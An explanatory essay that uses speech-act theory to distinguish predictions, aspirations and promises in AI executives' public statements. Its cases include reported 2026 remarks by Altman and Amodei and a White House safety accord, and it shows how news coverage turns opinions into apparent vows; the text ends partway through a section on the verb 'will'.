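# Predictions, aspirations and promises in AI executives' public remarks

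## How a prediction, an aspiration and a promise differ

The heads of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often speak in public about what their systems will be able to do, how soon, and what the companies will do about the dangers. These remarks may be predictions, aspirations or promises, and the speakers seldom say which. The difference matters when events turn out otherwise, because making a mistaken forecast is different from breaking a promise. The vocabulary for telling them apart comes from speech-act theory, the part of the philosophy of language that studies what people do in saying something. J. L. Austin founded the theory in postwar Oxford, and the American philosopher John Searle developed the best-known classification of speech acts.

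Suppose that the chief executive of an AI company is talking about one event, the end of an outside safety audit, and whether it will come before the company's next model goes on sale. The executive might say any of these:

- "The auditors will probably finish before we release the model."
- "I'd love to see the auditors finish before we release the model."
- "I promise you we won't release the model until the auditors finish."

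The company then releases the model in March, and the auditors finish in May. The forecast was false, the hope was not met, and the promise was broken. A listener who complains about the forecast has to argue that the executive misjudged or ignored the evidence. One who complains about the hope has little to go on, except perhaps a suspicion that the executive never cared much. The people who received the promise have a grievance of their own, and the executive owes them an explanation even if there were sensible reasons for releasing the model in March.

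The remarks already differ in February, when the auditors report that they are running late. The executive can correct the forecast by saying that May now looks more likely, as a good forecaster would, but saying this does not cancel the promise. While a speaker can take back a claim, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a promise as something the recipient may allow the speaker to take back.

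### Content and force

All three sentences concern the order of an audit and a release, but the executive puts the matter forward differently in each. Philosophers call what someone says the content of an utterance and how the speaker puts it forward its force, and write the two together as F(p), with F for the force and p for the content. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985) compares "You will leave the room" with "Leave the room!" Both have the same content, but a speaker would normally use the first to predict and the second to order. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) expresses the idea of John's leaving the room with five different forces: a question, a prediction, an order, a wish, and a conditional intention ("If John will leave the room, I will leave also").

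In those examples the grammar changes along with the force, but often the same sentence can have different forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. An executive's "we will" is ambiguous in the same way, and the several uses of "will" add to the ambiguity.

A perfect record of an executive's words can leave their force open, because force is not an unspoken part of the sentence, such as a silent "I predict" before "the auditors will finish." The encyclopedia gives two arguments for this. First, if "I predict" were a silent part of the sentence, a speaker who made a prediction and then added "I don't mean that as a prediction" would be contradicting herself, but her remark is only odd. Second, people also utter "I predict you'll be more punctual" with some force, presumably that of an assertion.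 By the same reasoning, the speaker really said "I assert that I predict that you'll be more punctual", and so on without end.

News reports often obscure the difference between a prediction, an aspiration and a promise by using the verb "announce". Searle observes in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that people can announce orders, promises and reports, so announcing is a way of performing a speech act, not a kind of speech act. Readers of a headline that a company "announced" outside audits for all its models still have to find out whether the company promised them.

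### Purpose, direction of fit and state of mind

Searle lists twelve ways in which speech acts can differ and bases his classification mainly on three, including the purpose of the act and the state of mind it expresses. The purpose of a description is to represent how something is, the purpose of an order is to get someone to act, and the purpose of a promise is to put the speaker under an obligation. Someone who asserts something expresses a belief, and someone who promises expresses an intention, even if they don't have that belief or intention.

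In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) devised the standard illustration of direction of fit, which Searle retells. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list of beans, butter, bacon and bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical, but the shopper is supposed to make his purchases fit his list, while the detective is supposed to make his list fit the purchases. If the detective has written "bacon" and finds that the man took pork chops, he can correct his list. If the shopper comes home with pork chops instead of bacon, editing the list won't correct his mistake.

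A forecast is meant to match what happens, so an executive may revise it when it turns out to be wrong. If a company isn't doing what an executive promised, however, it has to change what it does, because revising the promise would not fulfill it.

With these tools Searle sorts speech acts into five classes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Purpose | Direction of fit | State of mind expressed | Example |
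|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | To present something as true | Words to world | Belief | "The model passed its tests." |
| Directives | To get the hearer to do something | World to words | Want | "Please report any faults you find." |
| Commissives | To commit the speaker to a course of action | World to words | Intention | "You have my word that we'll pay for the audit." |
| Expressives | To express a feeling about something that speaker and hearer take as fact | None | Regret, gratitude and so on | "I'm sorry we released it early." |
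| Declarations | To make something so by saying it | Both at once | Usually none | "I appoint you head of safety." |

Searle first called assertives "representatives"; the newer name appears in his book with Vanderveken. In his notation, an assertive has the form ⊢↓B(p) and a commissive the form C↑I(S does A). The first sign gives the purpose, the arrow gives the direction of fit, and B and I stand for belief and intention. The content of an assertive, p, can be any proposition, but the content of a commissive is always that the speaker, S, performs some future act, A.

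Predictions are assertives, and Searle and Vanderveken define predicting as asserting something about the future while taking it for granted that one has evidence. Promises are commissives, but they differ from others in that class in two ways. A promise is made to a hearer for that hearer's benefit, and it puts the speaker under an obligation. A vow is also a commissive, but a person can vow to do better without making the vow to anyone.

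Each class also has its own scale of strength. Searle contrasts "I guess Bill stole the money" with "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money", and both are assertives. Likewise, adding certainty to a forecast makes it a stronger assertion but never a promise, though it is a common mistake to treat an executive's confident forecast as halfway to one. An executive who is certain that machines will outthink people by 2030 has made a very strong assertion, while one who says "you can more or less count on us for the audit" has made a weak promise.

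### Why aspirations have no single place

Hopes and goals are harder to classify. "I'd love to see the auditors finish first" expresses a desire, and directives are the class in Searle's scheme that expresses desire. But a directive is an attempt to get the hearer to act, and the executive may not be asking anyone for anything. Hopes don't fit easily among the expressives either, because Searle gives expressives no direction of fit on the grounds that they take the truth of their content for granted. Someone who apologises for stepping on a toe assumes that it happened, but someone who hopes for a timely audit cannot assume there will be one. In his 1965 paper Searle simply calls "Would that John left the room" the expression of a wish, and his later classification has no class that clearly fits it. Searle and Vanderveken define expressives more broadly, as expressions of psychological states,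 but add that every speech act with a content expresses such a state. Their definition would include hopes, but calling a hope an expressive would then tell us very little about it.

The linguist Mikhail Kissine argues in *Illocutionary Forces and What Is Said* (2009) that some sentences only represent a desire. "Get well soon" and "Please, don't rain," for example, don't order anyone to do anything. A speaker represents a desire without performing a directive when the desire gives no one present a reason to act on it. Many executives' hopes for humanity probably belong in this category.

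Kissine, following Searle, also distinguishes desires, which are fulfilled however the world comes to match them, from intentions, which are fulfilled only if they cause the match. This helps separate hoping from intending. If a regulator forces the company to wait for the auditors, the executive's hope that it would wait has come true, but an intention to wait has not been fulfilled, because it did not cause the wait.

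Stating a goal is partly a report about the present. An executive who says "Our goal is to have every model audited by 2028" is claiming that the company has that goal now, and the claim can be false when it is made. If the company has put no money or people behind the audits, a critic can fairly reply that it has no such goal. If the company tries hard but half the models are still unaudited in 2028, it has missed its goal, but the executive's statement was still true. An aspiration therefore expresses a desire and often also makes a claim about the speaker's present aims, but neither entitles a listener to the outcome.

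### Searle's conditions for a promise

Searle asked what conditions must hold for someone to make a promise in uttering a sentence. He dealt only with full, explicit promises, setting aside hints, elliptical phrases and borderline cases, and he doubted that any list of conditions would match ordinary usage exactly. Some of his conditions apply to all serious talk: the parties understand the language, and nobody is joking, acting in a play or speaking under threat. The others are particular to promising. "Our models will be safe" is a good test of them because it sounds very much like a promise and almost any AI company might say it.

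A promise must be about the speaker's own future act. Searle uses "act" broadly to include refraining from something, doing it repeatedly, or staying in a certain condition. But nobody can promise that someone else will do something, only to see to it that they do. "Our models will be safe" describes how products will behave and names no act by the company. To hear it as a promise, a listener has to supply an act, such as "we will test our models" or "we will withhold the ones that fail".

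The act must also be within the speaker's power, though accounts differ slightly on this point. Searle lists no separate condition for it. He thinks that anyone who intends to do something believes it is possible, so he treats this as part of the sincerity condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter and says that one can promise only what is future and under one's control. The difference matters when an executive is overconfident about a model's safety, which depends on how training turns out and on users and attackers the company does not control. On Searle's account, an executive who sincerely believes the company can manage all this meets the condition, and may have promised something impossible. On the encyclopedia's account, the remark was never a promise of safety. A promise to test a model or hold it back is safer on either account.

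Next, the hearer must want the thing done, and the speaker must believe so. Searle uses this condition to distinguish promises from threats. A teacher who tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" if the paper is late is giving a warning. Searle explains that people use "I promise" for emphasis because it is among the strongest expressions of commitment in English. They also use it to emphasize assertions, as when someone accused of theft answers "I promise you I didn't". Similarly, an executive who says "I promise you, this technology will change everything" is making an emphatic forecast. Nearly everyone wants safe models, so the test sentence meets this condition. Audiences are more divided over a remark like "we will automate most office work", and some listeners would hear it as closer to the teacher's warning.

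A promise also requires some doubt, on at least one side, that the speaker would do the thing anyway. Searle's example is a happily married man who promises his wife that he will not desert her in the next week, which is likely to cause more anxiety than comfort. Listeners assume that a promise has a point, so they infer that the matter was in doubt. "Our models will be safe" meets this condition too, since no one takes the safety of AI systems as settled. People can still promise what they already owe, as the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah pointed out. The old words on banknotes, for example, promised to pay the bearer. A company's promise to obey an existing law may likewise have a point, if anyone doubted that the company would obey it.

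For Searle, anyone who makes a promise takes responsibility for intending to keep it, which is why "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" is absurd. He first requires the speaker to have that intention, as a condition of sincere promises, and then loosens the requirement because an insincere promise is still a promise. If internal messages later showed that an executive never meant to wait for the auditors, they would be evidence that the promise was dishonest, but not that there was no promise.

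Finally, the speaker must intend the utterance to put him under an obligation to act. Searle calls this the essential condition, and holds that a speaker who can show he had no such intention has shown that he made no promise. His example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who did not promise to marry the woman because he never meant to bind himself. The jury in the novel still finds against him, which suggests that hearers may not treat the speaker's intention as decisive. We can't tell from the sentence about safe models whether the speaker intends to take on an obligation. One executive might say it to reassure customers and accept being held to it, while another might be giving an opinion about where the engineering is heading.

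"Our models will be safe" meets two of the conditions for a promise, since hearers want it to be true and its truth is not obvious. But it does not name an act by the speaker, and the outcome is probably not fully under the speaker's control. The sentence alone does not show whether the speaker has the intention or accepts the obligation that a promise requires. Read strictly, it is a prediction about a product. It could also be a guarantee, which fits the words better than a promise does. For Searle and Vanderveken, a guarantee combines an assertion that something will be in a certain condition with a promise of compensation if it is not. A manufacturer who says "this kettle will not leak" often means both. An AI executive who means both should be able to say what the company will do for people if the model turns out unsafe, so asking about this is a quick way to find out whether a guarantee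 is meant.

### Statements of intention

"We plan to release the model in June" states an intention, which differs from both a prediction ("the model will probably be ready in June") and a promise ("I promise you the model in June"). Like a promise, it concerns the speaker's own action, but it doesn't give anyone a right to hold the speaker to it.

Anscombe rejected the idea that everyone simply feels the difference between predicting what one will do and expressing an intention to do it, and that a philosopher can leave it there. Grammar is no help, because one sentence can serve for both. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* takes up the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has not studied may be estimating the result, while a student who wants to be thrown out of the course may be declaring a plan. Anscombe's way of separating them is to look at the justification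 the speaker would give. An estimate of the future rests on evidence. An expression of intention rests on reasons for acting, and so a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. (She uses "prediction" broadly enough to include both, and "estimate" for what most people call a prediction.)

Suppose an executive says, "We are going to release in June," and is asked why. "Because the last three test runs finished early" supports an estimate, while "Because schools buy their software in the summer" gives a reason for choosing June and reveals an intention. Executives will often give both answers, and then the remark is both an estimate and a statement of intention. Kissine's example, "I won't be working here for long," may express either a belief that the boss is about to fire the speaker or an intention to resign. Anscombe allows that a speaker might declare an intention not to do something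 while also stating a belief that he will do it. An executive could sincerely say that the company is not going to cut corners and also believe that, under enough pressure, it will.

According to Anscombe, an expression of intention can be false in two ways. The speaker may be lying about the intention or may not carry it out. A speaker who lies is at fault when speaking, but one who doesn't carry out the plan may not be at fault, since people with honest plans change their minds. The contrast with a promise is sharpest here, because changing one's mind ends an intention but not the obligation created by a promise.

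Austin counted "intend" among the commissive verbs, but Searle removed it. He argued that saying "I promise" is promising, but saying "I intend" is not intending: "Intending is never a speech act". A person can intend something for years without saying so. Expressing an intention usually is a speech act, but a different one from promising. The distinction matters for reading AI companies' statements because readers can easily take "we intend" for a slightly politer "we promise".

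Kissine thinks that predictions and promises are closer than this suggests. In his analysis, a promise has the structure of a prediction about one's own intentional action, and the obligation arises afterwards. A person who sincerely intends to do something is certain of doing it, given the beliefs on which the intention rests. If the hearer has no reason to think those beliefs mistaken, the hearer comes to believe that it will happen. If that belief matters to the hearer's life, the speaker is responsible if it turns out to be false, and because people shun cheats, the speaker gains a new reason to follow through. That reason survives even if the original intention fades. Where nothing in the hearer's life depends on the matter, no such obligation arises, so "Tomorrow I will wear a green shirt" remains a statement of intention. Kissine's account would explain why companies sometimes find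 themselves bound by what they thought were plans, and it gives the hearer a larger role in promising than Searle's list does.

### One remark, several acts

The remarks discussed so far have each had one force, but real remarks often have several. *Speech Acts*, a survey of the field by Harris, Fogal and Moss, gives the example of a trader with a telephone at each ear who shouts "Sell!" One broker hears an order to sell Apple shares and the other an order to sell Google shares, and the trader has given both. The survey suggests that politicians' coded phrases work in a similar way, with one message for the public and another for a section of it. An AI executive on a stage may have investors, regulators, employees and customers in the room. "Every model gets an outside audit from now on" could be an instruction to the staff, a promise to the regulators and a forecast of costs to the investors,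 in which case it would be a mistake to argue about which of these it really was.

Listeners can read more speech acts into a remark than the speaker performed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who asks whether you intend to quit smoking probably hopes that you will, but has not thereby suggested it. On the encyclopedia's account, speakers perform the additional act only if they intend the audience to understand the remark that way and the audience can recognise that intention. An executive who talks warmly about audits has shown a favourable attitude to them, but listeners need more evidence than that to conclude that the executive made a promise.

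### What fixes the force

Words alone do not make a remark a promise, and Harris and colleagues sort theories of what does into five families. Conventionalists, who follow Austin, hold that a speaker performs a speech act by acting in line with conventions, which most of them now take to be conventions of language. Intentionalists, who follow the philosopher Paul Grice, hold that the speaker must intend a certain response from the hearer and intend the hearer to recognise that intention. Functionalists look at the past effects of a type of utterance that explain why people keep producing it. Expressionists look at the state of mind that the speaker expresses. Normative theorists hold that a speech act is fundamentally a change in what people are entitled to and what they owe.

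Each family of theories has cases it has trouble explaining. Conventionalists have to deal with sentences like "Can you lend me a hand tomorrow?", which may be a request or a question about someone's schedule, because the conventions of English do not settle which it is. Intentionalists have to explain why a speaker cannot use just any words to mean just anything. They answer that a rational speaker cannot intend to communicate something the hearer has no chance of grasping from the words. Functionalists struggle with new sentences, which have no past effects, and expressionists with the trader and his two telephones. The best-known normative theory holds that one must assert only what one knows, but nobody has shown how to extend it to requests or advice.

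Searle combines convention with intention, and he uses a story to show that intention is not enough. An American soldier, captured by Italians in the Second World War, wants them to take him for a German officer, so he recites the only German he remembers, a line of poetry about the land where the lemon trees bloom. He intends his captors to think he is telling them that he is an officer, but he has not meant that, because the words do not mean it. Searle also uses convention to explain why a promise creates an obligation. He compares this to asking how a touchdown can create six points, since in both cases a rule makes the one count as the other. Intentionalists can instead trace the obligation to the expectations that people form once they have coordinated their intentions, while normative theorists can start from the obligation itself.

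These disagreements hardly affect the clear cases. Everyone in the debate would call the executive's "I promise you we won't release the model until the auditors finish" a promise. The disagreements matter when an executive says later, "I was only describing our plan." An intentionalist would ask what the executive meant the audience to recognise, a conventionalist would look at the wording, and a normative theorist would ask what the exchange entitled the audience to expect. Some normative theorists also hold that a speaker's social position can change the force of a speech act against the speaker's own intentions. Two observers can agree on every fact about such a remark and still disagree on whether it was a promise, because they are unknowingly using different theories.

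### A theory that lets forecasts count as promises

In *A static Theory of Promises*, the computer scientists Jan Bergstra and Mark Burgess (2008) go further and loosen the boundary of what counts as a promise. They wanted a definition that would work for machines as well as people, so that a resistor in a catalogue can "promise" 500 ohms to within five per cent. They define a promise as an apparent intention that is on record beyond the promiser, regardless of what lies behind it, so a letter of intent is a promise, and so is a private plan once it leaks to the press. They also separate promises from obligations. They say each promise has an obligation attached, but the obligation may be empty and does not capture what the promise is.

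Unlike a promise, a prediction cannot oblige its maker to bring the event about, though a failed one may hurt the maker's reputation. Nor does the maker have to do anything for the prediction to be judged. Some writers recognize this difference but propose that a theory built for a special purpose may count predictions as promises anyway. In their example, a tour operator can promise a client good weather for next week's trip.

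Merging predictions with promises is reasonable when the aim is to judge how far to rely on a source, since wrong forecasts and broken promises both lower trust. It doesn't work for deciding whether someone has been wronged, because the client who gets rained on has no complaint against the operator's conduct. The theory has not always merged the two. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2014) lists predictions and promises as separate ways for independent agents to coordinate, along with suggestions, proposals and warnings.

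Under the earlier test, a statement is a prediction only if its maker plays no part in the outcome. A weather forecast passes this test, but an executive's forecast that AI will soon write most of the world's software fails it if the executive runs a company that sells AI for writing software.

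## Establishing what was said, by whom and for whom

Most people learn about executives' remarks from news reports, and reporters have to shorten and reword what they hear. Someone who starts from a report may classify a sentence the executive never said. The first step is therefore to recover the exact words, the full passage, the question the executive was answering, the date and any later edits.

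### What paraphrase loses

In the autumn of 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared on Politico's podcast *Decoded*. The interviewer asked where he and OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new rules for AI. Altman replied, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening," and gave the technology's benefits as the reason. The body of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) article, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, keeps "should", but the headline uses "has to" and the web page's title uses "must". Altman was recommending a trade-off, while "must" makes it sound as if he was telling people they had no choice. The headline and page title also leave out the limit he set in the same interview, when he said not to accept "the really catastrophic risk."

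Altman's remark was not a promise in any of these versions, but rewording can also create a promise that nobody made. In a 2023 blog post, "Planning for AGI and beyond", he wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing AI systems might shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans." One reader, commenting on *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, took this to mean that OpenAI was "ready to stop the continuous deployment". But a company can change its plans significantly without stopping, for example by releasing models more slowly or to fewer people. If OpenAI had done that, this reader would have thought it had broken its word.

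The same page shows why earlier versions are useful. Altman had shared a draft of the post with the page's author, who later marked Altman's cuts in red and his additions in blue. A draft is not a promise to the public, but a sentence cut from it is some evidence of what the writer did not want to say. A company that deletes a published promise from its website is still bound by it, but the people who received the promise will find it hard to complain unless somebody kept a dated copy.

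Some remarks have almost no content without the question they answer. "I think that will happen," Altman told *Fortune* on Friday 11 September 2026. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that the interviewer had asked why Altman didn't get in a room with Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and make a plan for the safety issues. So "that" means a meeting, a plan, or both. The article opens with the possibility of "a pact to slow AI development", but the question as reported did not mention slowing down. Altman was predicting something that four people would have to agree on, and he declined to "pre-announce private discussions".

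In a smaller example from the same article, Altman said he didn't think they could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on safety. Oreskovic summarized this as a need for more safety work "before progressing any further". Without "much", the remark is closer to a claim that development had to stop.

*Fortune* published this interview on Saturday, an hour after Amodei released an essay calling for a slowdown. Altman had spoken the day before, but a reader going by the publication date could easily take his words for a reply to the essay.

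### Altman's post of 12 September 2026

Altman replied to Amodei's essay that Saturday on the social network X. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, puts the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Altman's post at 12:30 p.m. Reporters quoted the sentence "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" from the post, where "the frontier" means the most advanced AI models.

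Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, quotes that sentence and paraphrases the rest of the post. Amodei had announced in the essay that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. In Constantin's account, Altman praised the idea, said OpenAI would do the same, and promised more news soon. Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks.

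The table sets Altman's words beside the wording of the two reports.

| Wording | Whose words | What a reader would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Altman's | He thinks AI development needs pacing |
| OpenAI would do the same | Constantin's paraphrase of Altman | OpenAI will let outside evaluators in |
| OpenAI "will match Anthropic's safety commitment" | Constantin's | OpenAI will let them in on the same terms |
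| "a common commitment" | Constantin's | The two companies have an agreement |
| "hit the brakes" | Berkowitz's headline | The companies have started to slow down |
| "vowed to limit themselves" | Berkowitz's | The companies' leaders have promised to slow down |

The sentence in quotation marks contains no promise. Altman agrees and says what is needed, but people often agree that they need to do something without promising to do it. If he promised anything, he did so in the words that Constantin reports as "OpenAI would do the same". If he wrote "we will do the same", most readers would reasonably take that as a promise to give evaluators access. But both "we will" and "we would" become "would" in reported speech, so we can't tell from the paraphrase whether Altman attached a condition. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the remark should quote the post itself, which Constantin's article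 links to.

Even on the most generous reading, the promise covers evaluators, not the speed of development. The headline of Constantin's article obscures this. After the part about backing the call to slow down, it adds "and says OpenAI will do the same", so people who read only the headline would believe that OpenAI had promised to slow down. In the article itself, "the same" refers to evaluators' access.

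"Match" is a fair summary of "do the same", but it suggests equal terms. Anthropic's version gives the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, and none of these details appears in Constantin's account of Altman's post. If OpenAI gave evaluators laptops but no right to publish, it would not have "matched" Anthropic, but it is less clear whether it would have broken Altman's promise.

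"A common commitment" goes further, because it implies that the companies owe something to each other. Two companies that separately announce the same plan have not made an agreement, and neither wrongs the other if only one follows through. Constantin also puts Altman's reply "a day after" Amodei's call, while Berkowitz's timeline puts it only two and a half hours after. Two and a half hours is very little time to negotiate anything, or for OpenAI to work out what "the same" would involve, though its earlier internal discussions may have covered some of it.

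Berkowitz applies "vowed" to four men, but the word fits some of them badly. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay in a sentence or two and, in the words Berkowitz quotes, did not mention anything their own companies would do. The article is more careful elsewhere, leaving open whether the companies agree on what "slow" means and whether they will "follow through". It also reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He would have had little reason to dare them if he thought they had already promised to do so.

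In his post, Altman agreed that AI development needs pacing and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. This summary is less dramatic than the headlines, but it is more accurate and separates his opinion about the industry from what he said his company would do.

### Speaking for oneself, the company or the industry

In his post, as reported, Altman speaks in three roles. He gives his own opinion when he writes "I agree." The "we" in "we need to pace the frontier" most likely means all the leading AI developers, since no single company could pace the frontier alone. His statement about evaluators concerns OpenAI.

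The capacity in which someone speaks matters because people can promise only their own conduct. A chief executive can normally also promise on the company's behalf, since the job carries that authority and listeners are entitled to assume it. But no chief executive has authority over competitors. When Amodei writes "We must slow the pace" and adds, as Oreskovic reports, that this requires coordination across the American industry and some kind of international pact, he is saying what he thinks the industry should do. By contrast, Oreskovic writes that Anthropic "is committing" to the measure on evaluators. If Anthropic trained its next model as fast as ever while its rivals did the same, critics could accuse Amodei of not following his own advice, but they would have a weaker case that Anthropic had broken a promise.

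Replacing "we" with the company's name often helps show whether the speaker meant the company. "Anthropic must slow the pace at which Anthropic improves its models" is a different claim from the one Amodei made. But in the podcast interview, the question was about Altman and OpenAI's view, so "OpenAI believes that the world should accept some bad things" is a fair rendering of his answer.

A remark's wording is a more reliable guide than its location to whether an executive was speaking personally or for the company. Amodei was speaking for Anthropic when he announced a measure that the company would have to carry out, even though he did so on his personal website, which suggests personal opinions.

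Interviews are spontaneous, and the interviewer chooses the subject. One verb may mean little in an answer that contains "you know" and "I think I think", as Altman's answers to *Fortune* do. But there is often a recording, so anyone can check the wording and hear the question.

The wording of a social media post carries a little more weight than that of a spoken remark, but an executive may write a post in a minute. Constantin writes "OpenAI has said" and links to a post on Altman's own account. Attributing the post to OpenAI is reasonable for the statement about evaluators, since Altman runs the company that would admit them, but less reasonable for his opinion that frontier AI development needs pacing.

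Reposting someone else's words commits a person to less than writing them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that he believed no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, omits "for much longer". Altman reposted the essay and called it important. People can call an essay important and still disagree with parts of it, so the repost is poor evidence that Altman held Pachocki's view and worse evidence that OpenAI had adopted it as policy.

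On a company's policy page, "we" usually means the company, and several people probably approved the text. The page may still contain no promises. For example, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists "three main goals" and states an "internal belief" that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. These are official statements of goals and a forecast.

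Some company pages also name an author. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* attributes a sentence from *Built for broad benefit* to "the company" and then describes the text as a memo by Altman and Pachocki. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* remarks that OpenAI credited its document "Our Principles" to Altman as if it were "something of a personal mission statement". Unlike a purely personal statement, the document would presumably still apply if Altman left, until OpenAI replaced it, because the company published it as its own principles.

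### The White House accord

Signed documents remove some of these doubts. On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Altman's post, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a text at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman did not sign. The headline *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) is slightly wrong, because Brockman is OpenAI's president, not its CEO.

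The title can also mislead. Trump published the text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it is simply about AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, so a reader who comes across the title in ten years could easily suppose that six companies had made promises about such systems.

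The document also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and gives the wording of its first points, which begin with the verbs "Implement" and "Empower". In Mascellino's account, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should establish" four layers of controls:

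- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that problems get fixed.

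The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers concerns the pace of development, so the text OpenAI signed later that month contains no promise to slow down, even if some readers took Altman's post as one.

A person can sign a statement that companies "should" do something without promising to do it. The accord goes further because of its title and a clause about the future. According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted in that clause that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they committed to the measures regardless. If that summary is accurate, the signatories promised the four layers. Because the summary is a paraphrase too, a careful reader would check the clause against the signed pages, which Trump posted on Truth Social.

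The accord seems to bind the companies, not the executives personally. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that six companies signed, while Mascellino writes that the executives did. These accounts don't conflict, because a company can sign only through a person. The duties fall on "every company", so they would apply to OpenAI even though Altman's name is missing, and would still apply if Brockman left. It's less clear which company each signature covers. Mascellino lists Pichai for Google, while Tom's Hardware lists him for Alphabet, Google's parent. Musk appears for xAI in one report and SpaceXAI in the other.

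How much the companies promised is a separate question. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire an auditor, let the auditor examine very little, and claim to have kept its word. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favorable, seeing a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but also finds questions unanswered.

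The White House's earlier *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is more specific than the accord in some respects. It uses "Commit to" where the accord has "should", for example in a clause on red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find their faults). Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The text also records that the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

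Reporters described the 2026 accord in many ways. The Tom's Hardware headline uses both "promise" and "pledge". Duball also calls it a "four-point AI safety plan" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as "requiring" the four layers, which is stronger than "should" and could lead readers to think a regulator was involved. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

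"Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* puts it next to "voluntary", and the two are compatible, since people make promises voluntarily and are morally bound by them afterwards. The phrase describes a promise fairly well, but Trump's description of the accord doesn't settle what the other signers meant by it. Comments by Amodei and Sacks don't change what the companies signed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

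### What to record before interpreting a remark

- The exact words, with any paraphrase marked as such and credited to the reporter who wrote it.
- The question or earlier statement that the speaker was answering, and the sentences on either side.
- The date and time when the person spoke, and separately the date of publication.
- Where the words appeared, whether anyone has edited them since, and where to find a saved copy.
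- Whether the words are first-hand or come from someone else, as with *Bloomberg*'s report, from anonymous sources, of what Altman told his staff about slowing down.
- The speaker's or signer's position at the time, and the exact company the person represented.
- Whom each "we" refers to, sentence by sentence.
- Any word such as "vow", "pledge" or "commitment" that appears in the coverage but not in the original.

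## Reading the verb: will, expect, aim, commit

Once the exact words are on record, the main verb is a good place to start. English has separate verbs for hoping, planning and promising, and executives mostly use them in their ordinary senses. But Searle calls differences between verbs "a good guide but by no means a sure guide" to differences between speech acts. An executive can promise something without using the word "promise", or talk about "commitments" without promising anything. The example sentences in this section are invented unless a speaker is named, and most come in pairs that differ in one respect.

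### The uses of "will"

"Will" is the hardest of these verbs to interpret because people use it for forecasts, plans and promises. In *Motivations for specialisation*, the linguist Dietrich (2025) distinguishes many meanings, including prediction ("It will rain"), intention ("We will go to the cinema later"), willingness ("Will you help me with this?") and command ("You will leave now"). She reports, citing a corpus study by Nesselhauf, that "will" expresses prediction much more often than intention. Without other evidence, a reader should therefore guess that a sentence with "will" is a forecast.

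The rest of the sentence usually tells us more than this average does. Compare:

- "We will need more chips next year."
- "We will buy more chips next year."

"We will need chips" is a forecast, because needing chips is something that happens to a company. "We will buy chips" at least states an intention, because companies buy chips on purpose. Changing the subject of the sentence has a similar effect. "The model will pass the outside tests" is a prediction about a product, while "We will send the model for outside tests" is about what the company will do. To find statements of intention, readers can look for "we", or the company's name, with a verb for something people do deliberately.

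Some sentences leave out who will act. "The results will be public by June" could be a forecast that a journalist will get hold of them, whereas "We will publish the results by June" names the company as the one that will act.

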